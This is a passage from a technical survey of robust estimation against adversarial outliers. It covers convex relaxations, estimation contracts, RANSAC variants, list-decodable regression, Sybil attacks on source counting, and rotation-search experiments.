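Fitting a model has the same difficulty. The hardness results already mentioned for least trimmed squares, consensus maximization and truncated least squares concern the worst possible input as the number of unknowns grows. A line has only two unknowns, so a program can fit one by trying every pair of points. But when each sample contains 40 observations and half of all observations are outliers, RANSAC needs about five trillion samples to succeed with probability 0.99.

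Carlone reviews a way of solving many individual cases by convex relaxation, which replaces the hard problem with an easier one whose optimum is at least as good:

1. Write the problem in polynomials. The equation z<sub>i</sub>² = z<sub>i</sub>, for example, forces the switch that keeps or discards observation i to be 0 or 1.
2. Treat every product of unknowns, up to a chosen degree, as a separate variable, and arrange these variables in a matrix.
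3. Drop the requirement that the entries really are products of the same few numbers, and keep only the weaker requirement that the matrix is positive semidefinite (the matrix version of a number not being negative).
4. Solve this semidefinite program, which takes polynomial time, and convert the result into an ordinary model.

The relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the cost of any real model. For the seven points in the first section, the line y = x has a truncated least-squares cost of 1.28. If the relaxation also gives 1.28, no line has a lower cost. If it gives 1.10, a better line might still exist. Researchers have often found that the relaxed optimum equals the true minimum in robotics problems when the products in the matrix have low degree, but the matrix grows quickly. With 100 unknowns, it has 5,151 rows at the second level of the method and 4,598,126 at the fourth. Real problems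 often have more than 100 unknowns because each observation's switch is one.

The theorems need conditions on the inliers to guarantee an accurate answer even when the two values differ. One of them, *hypercontractivity*, requires that no direction depends on a few extreme inliers. For example, 99 of 100 inliers might give no information about one parameter, while the last has a coefficient of 10 for it. If all 100 had a coefficient of 1 instead, the average squared coefficient would still be 1, but the average fourth power would fall from 100 to 1. Hypercontractivity limits the ratio between such averages. Without it, an adversary could leave the parameter undetermined by deleting one observation.

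*Anti-concentration* is a stronger condition. It requires that any wrong model match the true model's predictions on at most a small share of the inliers. Gaussian coefficients satisfy both conditions. Coefficients that are randomly +1 or −1 are hypercontractive but not anti-concentrated, because raising one parameter of the true model by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged for half of the inliers. An adversary could use those inliers as support for the wrong model.

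The theorems also require both conditions to be *certifiable*, meaning they can be proved by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. The relaxed solution is a matrix that need not correspond to any actual model, so ordinary theorems about models may not apply to it, but inequalities with a sum-of-squares proof do.

### Estimation contracts

Carlone defines an estimation contract as a set of conditions on the inliers that guarantee an algorithm's estimate is close to the truth. He proves a posteriori contracts, which apply once a program has certified its answer as optimal, and a priori contracts, which apply in advance to any data of a suitable kind.

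The a posteriori contract for consensus maximization covers linear models, in which observation i should equal A<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>θ° apart from an error of at most τ. Here θ° is the true model and A<sub>i</sub> contains the known coefficients for that observation. Suppose that at least (n + k)/2 of the n observations are inliers, and that any k inliers determine the model uniquely. Then

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\circ\| \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{j}\;\tau}{\min_{J}\,\sigma_{\min}(A_J)}$$

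The left side is the distance between the true model and θ̂, the model with the largest consensus set. J is any group of j observations from that consensus set, where j is any whole number from k to (2w − 1)n and w is the inlier ratio. A<sub>J</sub> is the matrix of the group's coefficients. Its smallest singular value, σ<sub>min</sub>, is the smallest combined change in the group's predictions when the model changes by one unit. The minimum is over all such groups.

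The true model has wn inliers, so the largest consensus set has at least wn members. This set and the true model's inliers must share at least (2w − 1)n of the n observations, which is k or more. Every shared observation is within τ of both models' predictions, so the two predictions differ by at most 2τ. Over j shared observations, the Euclidean norm of these differences is at most 2√j τ. Dividing by σ<sub>min</sub> gives a bound on the difference between the two models.

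For a line fitted with τ = 0.1, the bound on the combined error in slope and intercept depends heavily on the horizontal positions of the observations. If J contains two points at positions 0 and 1, σ<sub>min</sub> is 0.62 and the bound is 0.46. If the positions are 0 and 0.1, σ<sub>min</sub> is 0.07 and the bound is 4.0.

An adversary would therefore try to exploit inliers that determine the model poorly. Carlone gives an example with 15 points, nine of them on a true plane and six placed by an adversary. Nine is exactly the number of inliers the contract requires, since k = 3. But four of the nine lie on a straight line, and the adversary puts the six false points on a second plane that contains this line. The false plane then has ten points and beats the true one, which has nine. This does not violate the contract, because three points on a line do not determine a plane, so the second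 condition is not met.

Truncated least squares has a similar contract but requires more inliers. The number of additional inliers is the sum of the inliers' squared errors divided by τ². If a typical inlier has an error of half the tolerance τ, the required share of inliers rises from about one half to about two thirds.

These contracts can be only partly checked afterwards. A program can check that its model is optimal and compute the singular values, though searching every group is slow when j is large. But it cannot check that (n + k)/2 of the observations were honest. If 60 of 100 observations agree, all 60 may be honest or all 60 may be false, and the certificate of optimality is valid either way. Carlone suggests that a robot can trust an estimate with such a certificate. This is reasonable when errors are scattered, but against an adversary it assumes that most observations are honest.

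The a priori contracts do not require the relaxation to find the true optimum. For consensus maximization with more than half inliers and certifiable anti-concentration, the error is at most

$$M\left(\frac{w\eta}{2} + \frac{2(1-w)}{w}\right)$$

where M is the largest size a model can have and η is a small number set by the strength of the anti-concentration condition. When w is one half, the second term is 2M, which is useless because no two models are farther apart than that. The bound is still loose at w = 0.9. For a rotation in three dimensions, M is √3, and with η = 0.01 the bound is 0.39, which corresponds to a rotation error of about 16°. The theorem also needs at least the third level of the relaxation, while practical programs use the second.

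The contract for least trimmed squares assumes only hypercontractivity, but it requires the fourth level and tolerates fewer outliers. The permitted fraction of outliers never exceeds one in eight, and at the fourth level it is below 8%. The contract also limits only how badly the estimate fits the inliers, not how far it is from the truth. Carlone acknowledges that relaxations that need less computation perform much better in experiments than these theorems guarantee.

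### Finding a subspace among arranged outliers

In robust subspace recovery, the inliers lie on a flat surface through the origin, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, and the outliers can be anywhere else. Any k linearly independent inliers determine a k-dimensional surface. The error in an estimated surface is measured by an angle, which cannot be infinite, so the ordinary breakdown point has no meaning here. Maunu and Lerman instead ask how many outliers an algorithm can tolerate before it stops finding the exact surface.

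One earlier algorithm draws k + 1 observations at a time and stops when they fit on a k-dimensional surface. This works when outliers are scattered, because a sample that contains one almost never fits. But if an adversary puts all the outliers on one line through the origin, any sample with at least two of them passes the test, because two points on such a line span only one dimension. With 70% inliers, about 39% of the samples that pass contain outliers when the surface is a plane in three dimensions, and about 98% do when it is ten-dimensional.

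General RANSAC withstands this attack because it counts all the observations on each fitted surface instead of accepting any sample that lines up. If every set of k inliers determines the true surface, any other surface contains at most k − 1 inliers, though it may contain all the outliers. The true surface therefore has the most support as long as there are fewer than (n − k + 1)/2 outliers. With 500 observations and k = 10, RANSAC can tolerate up to 245 outliers.

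If a fraction w of the observations are inliers, drawing a sample of k observations with no outliers takes about w<sup>−k</sup> attempts on average. At 51% inliers, that is 840 attempts for k = 10 and 500 billion for k = 40. Maunu and Lerman show that the number stays roughly constant as k grows if the ratio of inliers to outliers grows in proportion to k. At ten inliers per outlier and k = 10, it is about 2.6. Earlier hardness results suggest that a ratio of this order is close to the lowest that any fast algorithm can handle in the worst case. Maunu and Lerman's analysis of RANSAC allows a slightly lower ratio, and they leave open how to reconcile this with the hardness results.

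If some sets of k inliers do not determine the surface, a few outliers can make a wrong surface contain more points than the true one. Maunu and Lerman construct a case in which nearly all the inliers sit at one point and each remaining dimension depends on a single inlier. Two identical outliers are then enough, because a surface that misses one of those single inliers but contains both outliers has one more point than the true surface. Adding thousands of inliers at the crowded point does not change this.

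Their guarantee also assumes that inliers lie almost exactly on the surface. *RANSAC Revisited* (Chen, Ma and Fattahi, 2025) identifies three weaknesses of the classical method. It is sensitive to noise, it is slow, and it requires the exact value of k. In the paper's tests, it failed when the guess was just one dimension too high. The paper's own algorithm, RANSAC+, works in two stages.

The first stage finds a surface with somewhat too many dimensions. It draws two observations, constructs the surface through them, and computes the median distance from the other observations to that surface. If the median is too large, it draws twice as many observations and tries again. A surface with too few dimensions misses one in which most inliers vary, so the median stays large. A large enough sample contains inliers that cover the true surface, and any outliers in it only add unnecessary dimensions.

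In the second stage, the program projects all the observations onto this surface and draws many batches from them. It ranks the singular values of each batch, which measure how far the batch extends in its main directions, and keeps the smallest value at each rank across all batches. At least one batch should contain only inliers, and beyond the k-th direction that batch contains only noise. Every batch should be at least half inliers, so the k-th value stays large in every batch. The program finds k from the sharp drop after the k-th value and takes the k-dimensional surface from the batch with the smallest (k+1)-th value.

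Chen and colleagues prove that the error depends on the size of the noise relative to the inliers' weakest direction, not on what the outliers look like. The running time is still exponential in k, as expected for an NP-hard problem, but the exponential part no longer grows with the number of observations or the dimension of the surrounding space.

The formal theorems apply to at most 10% corruption, far below RANSAC's limit of nearly one half for exact data. The algorithm needs estimates of the noise and the corrupted fraction. According to the paper, the algorithm does not need k, but the stopping threshold in the published listing contains k whenever there is noise.

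The proof also assumes that in every direction, at least three quarters of the honest distribution lies clearly away from zero. Suppose that in some direction only 55 of 100 honest observations do. If an adversary replaces ten of those 55 with points near zero, only 45 observations remain clearly away from zero, and the median distance no longer shows that the direction is missing.

### Small shifts to every observation

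All the guarantees so far protect against an adversary who changes some observations without limit. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, consider one who can change every observation but has a limited total budget. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change to observation i, the attacker must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta_i|^p \le \eta^p$$

where η is now the budget and p determines how changes of different sizes count against it. The *adversarial influence function* is the largest change the attacker can cause in the estimate, divided by η, as η shrinks to zero. The classical influence function measures the effect of moving a tiny fraction of the observations to one chosen place, however far away.

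The mean is more robust than the median under one of these measures and less robust under the other. Take thermometer readings of 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, and let p = 1 and η = 0.01, so the changes can total at most 0.05. The attacker can move the mean by at most 0.01, but can move the median by 0.05 by changing only the middle reading. The adversarial influence is therefore 1 for the mean and 5 for the median. If the attacker instead replaces 10.3 with 500, the mean rises to 108 and the median stays at 10.1.

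Huber's estimator, which limits the influence of residuals beyond a cutoff c, falls between the two. With p = 1, Lai and Bayraktar's formula gives it an adversarial influence of one divided by the share of observations within the cutoff. The greatest influence of a gross outlier is c divided by the same share. For Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, a cutoff of 2 gives 1.05 for small shifts and 2.10 for gross outliers. Lowering the cutoff to 1 gives 1.46 for both. Gross outliers then do less damage, but small shifts do more because fewer observations fall within the cutoff.

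Lai and Bayraktar therefore look for the estimator that minimizes adversarial influence while keeping classical influence below a chosen limit. The solution trims observations in the tails, as classical estimators do, but with different thresholds. Their analysis covers only single numbers and attackers with very small budgets.

Small shifts also matter for consensus methods, which keep any observation that fits the estimate to within τ. Carlone's a posteriori bound covers these shifts because it assumes only that each inlier's total error is at most τ, not that the errors are random. An attacker can push all the inliers the same way within that limit, and averaging over more observations then does not cancel the error as it would with random noise. A large τ therefore reduces accuracy more under attack than with an ordinary noisy sensor.

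## What is proved when false observations agree and outnumber the true ones

The guarantees in the previous section require true observations to outnumber false ones. Carlone notes that when they don't, robotics estimators often still recover a good answer if the false observations are random, but an adversary can make the false observations agree on any model it chooses.

### Two circles

Suppose a program has to recover a circle from 100 points, so k = 3. The true circle passes through 35 of the points, and an adversary has placed another 45 on a different circle. The remaining 20 are mistakes by honest sources, scattered at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, the points on each circle fit it exactly.

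The argument behind the one-half breakdown limit applies here too. If the 45 points were genuine and the adversary had placed the 35, all 100 points would have the same coordinates, so a program that sees only coordinates would give the same answer. That answer is wrong in at least one of the two cases. A program that chooses at random is still wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A more refined score doesn't help, because the program would compute it from the same coordinates.

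Outside knowledge, such as a limit on how many points the adversary controls, can settle which circle is true. If that limit is 40, the larger circle can be false only if at least five honest points lie on it by accident, which is very unlikely. Choosing the larger group therefore assumes that the adversary could not have supplied it.

### How many fabrications are enough

The adversary needs a false consensus set larger than the 35 true points, which can be less than half of the data. In this example, honest sources supplied 55 of the 100 points, yet the largest consensus set is false. This does not contradict the theorems in the previous section, because they count every false observation as corrupted, including honest mistakes, which puts the corruption here at 65%. Having mostly honest sources is a weaker condition than those theorems need.

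If a share a of the honest observations are correct, an adversary who controls a fraction f of all observations wins when f exceeds a(1 − f), or equivalently when

$$f > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

When honest sources are right 90% of the time, the adversary needs just over 47% of the observations. It needs 39% when they are right 35 times out of 55, as in the example, and a third when they are right half the time.

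A false model can also pass through some of the true observations, as the false plane in the previous section did, so the adversary needs fewer fabrications. If any k inliers determine the true model, a false model can pass through at most k − 1 of them. Two circles can cross at two points, so the adversary can draw its circle through two of the 35 true points. It then needs 34 fabrications, instead of 36, to fit more points than the true circle does.

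That reduction in fabricated observations is small here, but it matters when true observations are scarce. For a fundamental matrix, k = 7. If there are only eight true matches, a false matrix that fits six of them needs three fabricated matches to fit nine in total, against the true matrix's eight.

### More iterations make the error more certain

RANSAC finds the false circle when it draws three fabricated points, which happens with probability 0.45³ = 0.091 per sample if it draws with replacement. It draws three true points with probability 0.35³ = 0.043. Samples that mix the groups produce circles with little support. The program reports the true circle only if at least one sample contains three true points and no sample contains three fabricated ones.

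| Samples drawn | Chance of an all-fabricated sample | Chance of a clean sample | Chance of reporting the true circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 49 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.008 |
| 106 | 0.99996 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

The chance of a right answer peaks at about 15% after eight or nine samples, then falls towards zero. With so few samples, the program is right only when it happens to miss the better-supported circle.

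With adaptive stopping, the program sets w to 0.45 once it finds the false circle, which limits the run to 49 samples for s = 0.99. The true circle would need 106. The wrong answer comes mainly from choosing the circle with more points, not from stopping early. By the 49th sample, the program has probably already drawn a clean sample (the chance is 0.88) and rejected the true circle because it had ten fewer points. Although a run of 106 samples is more likely to find the true circle, it is less likely to report it. Stopping early does matter if the program keeps more than one candidate.

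### Returning a list

A program that can't determine which of two circles is correct can return both. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. The algorithm doesn't have to identify which one. They credit the idea to Balcan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2008.

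The list of candidate estimates needs about 1/w entries, where w is the fraction of inliers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, explain why it can't be much shorter. If the data form 1/w equal-sized clusters that are far apart, any of them could be the true one, so the list must include an answer close to each. With 20% inliers, that means five answers.

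*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches why the list of candidate means can stay short when the honest data are Gaussian. A candidate mean is plausible if a share w of the data could have come from a Gaussian centred on it. Suppose several plausible candidates are far apart, and each data point is assigned to the nearest one. At least half of each candidate's Gaussian falls in its own region, so each region holds at least w/2 of the data. Because the regions don't overlap, there can be at most 2/w such candidates, or five when w = 0.35.

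Fitting a model is harder, because groups of observations that fit different models can overlap. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, show that if a program lists every model that fits wn observations, an adversary can make the list grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Dividing the observations into separate groups of at least wn, each with its own model, limits the list to at most 1/w models. But an adversary can arrange the data so that they can be divided this way with every group's model far from the true one.

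Anti-concentration rules this out. It is the condition that a wrong model matches the true one on only a small share of the inliers. There are at most 1/w groups, so at least one contains a share w or more of the inliers, and that group's model fits all the inliers in the group. If no wrong model can match the true one on that many inliers, the group's model must be the true one.

Karmalkar and colleagues also prove that list-decodable regression is impossible in general without this condition. Their lower bound applies even when the honest data are random bits. For example, suppose each observation is a row of 1,000 random bits and an outcome, and the true rule is that the outcome equals one particular bit. If the outcomes are coin tosses, then for each of the 1,000 positions, about half the observations have an outcome equal to the bit in that position. Those observations look exactly like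 honest data whose rule uses that position. The list therefore needs 1,000 entries, even though w is one half.

When the condition holds in a form that a program can certify, the algorithm of Karmalkar and colleagues, which Carlone adapts to robot perception, works roughly as follows:

1. Consider all the groups of wn observations that fit one model within the tolerance. The true inliers form one of these groups.
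2. Find a mixture of such groups that spreads its weight over the observations as evenly as possible, by minimizing the sum of the squared weights. A convex relaxation does this without listing the groups.
3. For each observation, average the models of the groups that contain it.
4. Draw c/w observations at random in proportion to their weights, where c is a number the user picks, and return their averaged models as the list.

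Spreading the weight stops the program from committing itself to the adversary's group. In the example, a single group of 35 points has a sum of squared weights of 35. A mixture that covers all 80 points on the two circles gives each a weight of 0.44, for a sum of 15.3, so the program prefers the mixture. Each draw then selects a point on the true circle 44% of the time. The general guarantee is weaker, with a good answer from each draw at least w/2 of the time. The list therefore contains a good answer with a probability of at least

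$$1-\left(1-\frac{w}{2}\right)^{c/w}$$

For c = 10, the example needs 29 entries, which gives a probability of 0.996.

Unlike the number of samples RANSAC needs, the length of this list does not depend on k. The hard part is computing the relaxation instead. For Gaussian data, Karmalkar and colleagues prove a running time polynomial in the number of parameters, with an exponent of order 1/w⁸. At w = 0.35, that is about 4,400 times an unspecified constant. Carlone concedes that the guarantees fall short in practical problems. But in his experiments on estimating rotations, a version of the algorithm that needs less computation recovered accurate answers at outlier rates where consensus maximization and truncated least squares fail. When several rotations had generated different parts of the data, it recovered all of them.

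### How accurate the best entry can be

Even the best entry in a short list can be far from the true mean, however much data there is. When the inliers have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the method of Charikar and colleagues produces a list whose best entry is within about σ/√w of the mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this is essentially the best possible under that assumption. For Gaussian inliers with standard deviation 1, they show that the limit improves to order √log(1/w). With 1% inliers (w = 0.01) and ignoring constants, the two errors are 10σ and 2.1. Their algorithm can get close to the Gaussian limit, but only with a running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the dimension and 1/w. They also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better.

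A longer list can contain a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues show that reducing the error to b, for Gaussian data, takes a list of length

$$\exp\!\left(C\,\frac{\log^2(1/w)}{b^2}\right)$$

where C is a constant, and that no algorithm can manage with a list of lower order in the exponent. The length does not depend on the dimension, which is the surprising part of the result. They use w = 0.25 and b = 0.01 as a motivating example. At those values, the exponent is about 19,000 times C, so unless C is tiny, no computer could store the list. At b = 1, the exponent is only 1.9 times C.

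### Choosing with a few trusted observations

Choosing the right entry from the list still requires information from outside the data. Charikar and colleagues define a semi-verified setting, in which the program has n untrusted observations and a few verified ones that are guaranteed to come from the true distribution. They expect about log m verified observations to be enough to choose among m entries, or about log(1/w) for a list of about 1/w entries.

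The logarithm appears because each trusted observation eliminates a share of the wrong entries. If a trusted observation fits any given wrong entry with probability at most q, then t of them all fit it with probability at most q<sup>t</sup>. The chance that at least one of the m − 1 wrong entries fits all t observations is therefore at most (m − 1)q<sup>t</sup>. With 29 entries and q = 0.05, three trusted observations bring this below 0.4%, and a list ten times as long needs only one more to stay below that level. If the entries are harder to tell apart, with q = 0.5, then 29 entries require 12 trusted observations to bring the risk below 1%.

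Three exact points determine a circle without any other data, so using three trusted points to choose among candidate circles saves nothing. The saving comes with larger models. If a model has 40 parameters and each observation supplies one constraint, fitting it from trusted observations alone takes 40 of them, while choosing among 29 candidates may still take only three. The saving is smaller when high accuracy is required. The method of Chen, Compton and colleagues needs on the order of log L/b² trusted observations, where L is the length of its list of candidates, while estimating a d-dimensional mean directly takes about d/b². At w = 0.25 and b = 0.1, log L is about 190 times C. With C set to 1, a problem in 10,000 dimensions would need about a fiftieth of the trusted data that direct estimation takes.

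A list can also come from random sampling, as in RANSAC but without the final vote. Charikar and colleagues point out that if k verified observations are enough to learn a model, about (1/w)<sup>k</sup> random groups of k untrusted observations are likely to include one that contains only true observations. In the circle example, a program could draw 106 samples and keep every circle with at least 35 points. Its list would include the true circle with probability 0.99, and almost certainly the false one too. If both are on the list and q is 0.05, the program could use one trusted point to choose the correct circle 95% of the time. The number of samples has to suit the smallest group worth keeping. If the program set it from the largest group found so far, it would usually stop at 49 samples and miss the true circle about 12% of the time.

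The adversary must be unable to alter or predict the trusted observations. If it knows two of the trusted points in advance, it can draw the false circle through both and pass the check. The trusted observations must also concern the same quantity as the rest. For example, ten verified reports about yesterday's traffic are little help in deciding which of two accounts of today's traffic is true.

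Some later computations can use a short list of candidates without choosing among them. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) gives a method for learning a classifier from positive examples and a reference distribution, and shows that the method still works with a short list of reference distributions if one of them is suitable.

### Counting sources

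So far the adversary has had a fixed number of observations. When observations come from accounts, websites or software agents, the adversary may be able to create as many sources as it needs. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this problem and showed how hard it is to prevent.

In his model, participants know each other only through broadcast messages. Each honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present many. One honest participant has to decide which identities to accept, without an authority to vouch for them. The only direct evidence that two identities belong to different participants is that they complete a task that one participant could not complete alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one takes. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

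- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities.
- If the tests take place at different times, an attacker can reuse the same resources and present any number of identities.
- If a new identity needs only q accepted identities to vouch for it, then q dishonest participants can introduce any number of false ones. A smaller group with enough resources can do the same.
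- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can gain one identity for every q honest participants.

With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, a single ordinary computer can have 100 identities under the last limit. A system designed to work with up to a third of its identities false could then tolerate only one dishonest participant in 300.

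To rule out these attacks, all participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity at the same time. An identity accepted because others vouch for it would also need more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Without them or a trusted authority, the number of sources behind an answer doesn't show how many independent participants support it, because one participant can create many identities.

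Separate sources can also repeat the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that one cannot detect this from the reports alone. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both give the answer yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that yes is correct stays at 70%. If the reports are independent, it rises to 84.5%. A program given only the two reports must produce the same probability in both cases, so it is off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

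Bara tested the effect with a small language model that read invented company memos and estimated revenue. One method treated the estimates as independent and combined them into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, it did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the rate fell to 26.3%, because the range had narrowed without becoming more accurate. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the rate was 92.7%.

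Under Bara's model, m reports from one source are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent reports, where ρ is now the correlation between their errors. From the memo errors alone, Bara estimated ρ at 0.33, which makes 32 reports worth about 2.8. But the model also tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. Including that correlation raises ρ to about 0.81, and the 32 reports are then worth only 1.2. If a program knew that the 45 points on the false circle all came from one source, it could count them as one and choose the true circle.

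### Replies and what they assume

The most direct defense is a trusted authority that issues one credential per person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution. According to *Clear Human Web* (2026), it is hard to establish a single body that everyone in the world trusts, and demands for sensitive information scare users away. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that credential schemes stop working once people can resell or share credentials, or automated agents can generate them. An attacker can also take over agents that already have credentials, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes.

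Another approach is to make each identity expensive, which assumes that the adversary can't obtain identities much more cheaply than honest participants can. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) measure the cost of keeping an identity active, since an attacker who pays only once can use it indefinitely. With ordinary hash puzzles, fast hardware makes an identity a thousand to ten million times cheaper for the attacker. They propose a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so extra processors can't speed it up. This reduces the attacker's advantage to between two and eight times on ordinary processors, and to about 28 times on a hypothetical custom chip.

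Those improvements are large, but the adversary's remaining advantage still matters. In the circle example, the adversary needs 36 identities to outvote 35 true observations if its circle shares no points with the true one. At an eightfold advantage, those identities cost as much as 4.5 honest participants spend, so the defence works only if a wrong answer is worth less than that to the adversary. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about voting in online organizations, where checking that each voter is a distinct person helps only if credentials cost more than capturing the vote is worth.

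Provenance records show where each observation came from, so a program can count original sources instead of reports. When Bara's program used the known origin of each report, its range contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time, even with 32 reports from one memo. This method assumes that the records are complete and truthful. Two documents with different recorded origins may still share an unrecorded source, and anyone who wants to appear independent has a reason to falsify the record. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of AI agents on Base, a public blockchain network, where reviewers could attach a claimed proof of payment. Because nobody verified these claims, the study flagged the same share of reviews as Sybil reviews, 92.6%, among those with a claimed proof as among those without any evidence.

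Similar wording is a poor guide to whether reports share a source. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing how the reports presented their evidence shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of original sources shifted it by only 0.04.

Programs can also weight sources by reliability. Truth-discovery methods use the sources' estimated reliability to decide which answers are probably correct, then re-estimate each source's reliability from how often it gave those answers. If such a program starts with equal weights in the circle example, the false circle wins 45 to 35. The program then gives more weight to the 45 sources that support it, which increases its lead in the next round. Weighting helps only if the reliability estimates come from other questions on which the false sources were outvoted, and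 an adversary can answer those questions correctly to earn trust.

Some methods try to discount copied claims. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes one that first chooses values by majority vote, then estimates which sources copy from others and gives their votes less weight. It therefore starts from the vote that an adversary would try to win. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that several sources may copy from the same one, or copy through intermediaries, which makes copying harder to detect.

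Reputation systems have a related limit. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function, one that treats all participants alike, can resist Sybil attacks, although some asymmetric ones can. Defences based on social networks break the symmetry by starting from a few participants known to be honest and spreading trust along their connections. They assume that honest participants are well connected to one another and have few links to an attacker's false identities. Attacks at the edge of the network, where honest participants have few connections, defeat several of these methods.

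## Experiments on a single machine's sensors

Experimenters know which observations are false and can raise their share past one half to test whether estimators fail where the theorems imply they must. Carlone did this with rotation search, which takes pairs of directions and looks for the one rotation that turns the first direction in every pair onto the second. Satellites solve this problem to work out their orientation from the stars, and photo-stitching software solves it to join overlapping photographs.

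### A second rotation in the data

Each simulated problem had 50 pairs of directions with a little noise. A pair counted as an inlier if the first direction, once rotated, came within about 2.6° of the second. In the easier test, Carlone replaced between 10% and 90% of the second directions with random ones. Truncated least squares stayed accurate at very high outlier rates because even 45 random directions rarely fit the same wrong rotation. Each has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of falling within 2.6° of the direction a given rotation predicts.

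In the harder test, he picked a second rotation at random and generated all the false pairs from it. Truncated least squares recovered the true rotation when the false pairs were a minority, but returned the false rotation when they were a majority. The convex relaxation was tight in both cases, so with a majority of false pairs the program correctly certified that the false rotation minimized the objective.

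Carlone did not run trimmed least squares or consensus maximization here, but he argues that they must fail too. With 30 false pairs and 20 true ones, consensus maximization would pick the false pairs because there are more of them. Trimmed least squares, set to keep 20 pairs, can choose the 20 least noisy false pairs, which will usually fit better than the 20 true ones.

The list-decodable method did much better. Carlone's version, SLIDE, uses a smaller relaxation than the theory requires and returns one candidate for each of the 50 observations. With 40 false pairs and 10 true ones, the best candidate was off by less than 4° on average. When five different rotations each generated a fifth of the data, SLIDE recovered all five to within 2.6°.

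These errors are for the candidate closest to the truth, which a robot would still have to pick out. That may not be hard when the rotations are very different. A random wrong rotation turns a given direction to within 10° of the correct one less than 1% of the time, so one trusted pair would usually be enough. SLIDE also needs as input the share of pairs that a rotation should fit. When this was set to 90%, the share of pairs that were true, SLIDE returned only the rotation that fit those pairs. When Carlone set it to the smaller group's share instead, SLIDE found both rotations, provided that group had enough pairs. Each run took about three minutes on a laptop, which is far too slow for a moving robot.

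The theory does not explain this success. Carlone checked numerically whether the conditions behind his contracts held. In ordinary rotation search, anti-concentration held only when outliers made up at most 10% of the data. In an easier variant, where each observation is three perpendicular directions, it held up to 50%, still short of the cases where a list is needed. Hypercontractivity was easier to satisfy, and with a large enough constant it held for all the real image-stitching data he tried. But with constants typical of the simulated data, the theorem that relies on it covers only about one outlier in 10,000 observations at the lowest usable level of the relaxation. The a posteriori bounds were also loose. With random outliers, actual errors were below 1°, but the bound he could compute from groups of five observations exceeded the greatest possible distance between two rotations.

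Carlone simulated the false pairs in these experiments and chose the second, false rotation without looking at the true pairs, so the adversary was a mild one. He did not test a stronger adversary, which could inspect the true pairs first and choose a false rotation that differs from the true one by a turn about an axis close to several of the true directions. That rotation would fit those true pairs too.

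A robot whose camera mostly sees a large moving object gets the same kind of data without an adversary, because the points on the object fit one motion and those on the background fit another. Carlone suggests that a list-decodable method would recover both motions, so the robot could also track how the object is moving. His five-rotation test supports this, but he did not try the method on video.

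### Outliers on a plane

Chen and colleagues compared RANSAC with other methods for subspace recovery on 500 simulated points in 100 dimensions. The inliers lay exactly on a ten-dimensional surface. The outliers all lay on a plane at right angles to it and were spread about three times as widely as the inliers.

Most of the rival methods failed quickly as the share of outliers rose, because this arrangement violates their assumptions. Randomized-Find draws 100 points at a time and looks for samples that span fewer than 100 dimensions, which it treats as containing at least 11 inliers. But three outliers on one plane are enough to make a sample span fewer than 100 dimensions. Tyler's M-estimator assumes that outliers do not gather on a small surface. Two further methods minimize the sum of distances from the points to the surface, so distant outliers pull the estimate towards themselves.

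RANSAC performed better than any of them. Suppose that 100 of the 500 points are outliers that lie in a plane. A ten-dimensional surface containing that plane can include only eight more independent directions, so it fits the 100 outliers and eight inliers, while the true surface fits 400 points.

The same paper shows how easily RANSAC loses this advantage. With 20% outliers, RANSAC failed when Chen and colleagues asked for an 11-dimensional surface instead of a ten-dimensional one. The inliers span only ten dimensions, so any 11-dimensional surface through observed points must take at least one direction from an outlier. Adding Gaussian noise to every point also made the estimate much worse, because RANSAC builds its surface from only a few noisy points.

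RANSAC also became about 1,000 times slower when the true surface had 40 dimensions instead of ten. The number of points stayed at 500, so the slowdown came from the added dimensions. The sampling formula predicts most of this slowdown, since with 80% inliers, drawing 40 points that are all inliers takes about 810 times as many attempts as drawing ten.

Chen and colleagues' method, RANSAC+, handled all three changes in their tests. Its first stage overestimated the dimension by a factor of at most 1.91, an error the second stage is designed to correct. Classical RANSAC was still more robust than RANSAC+ when it was given the exact dimension and the data had no noise.

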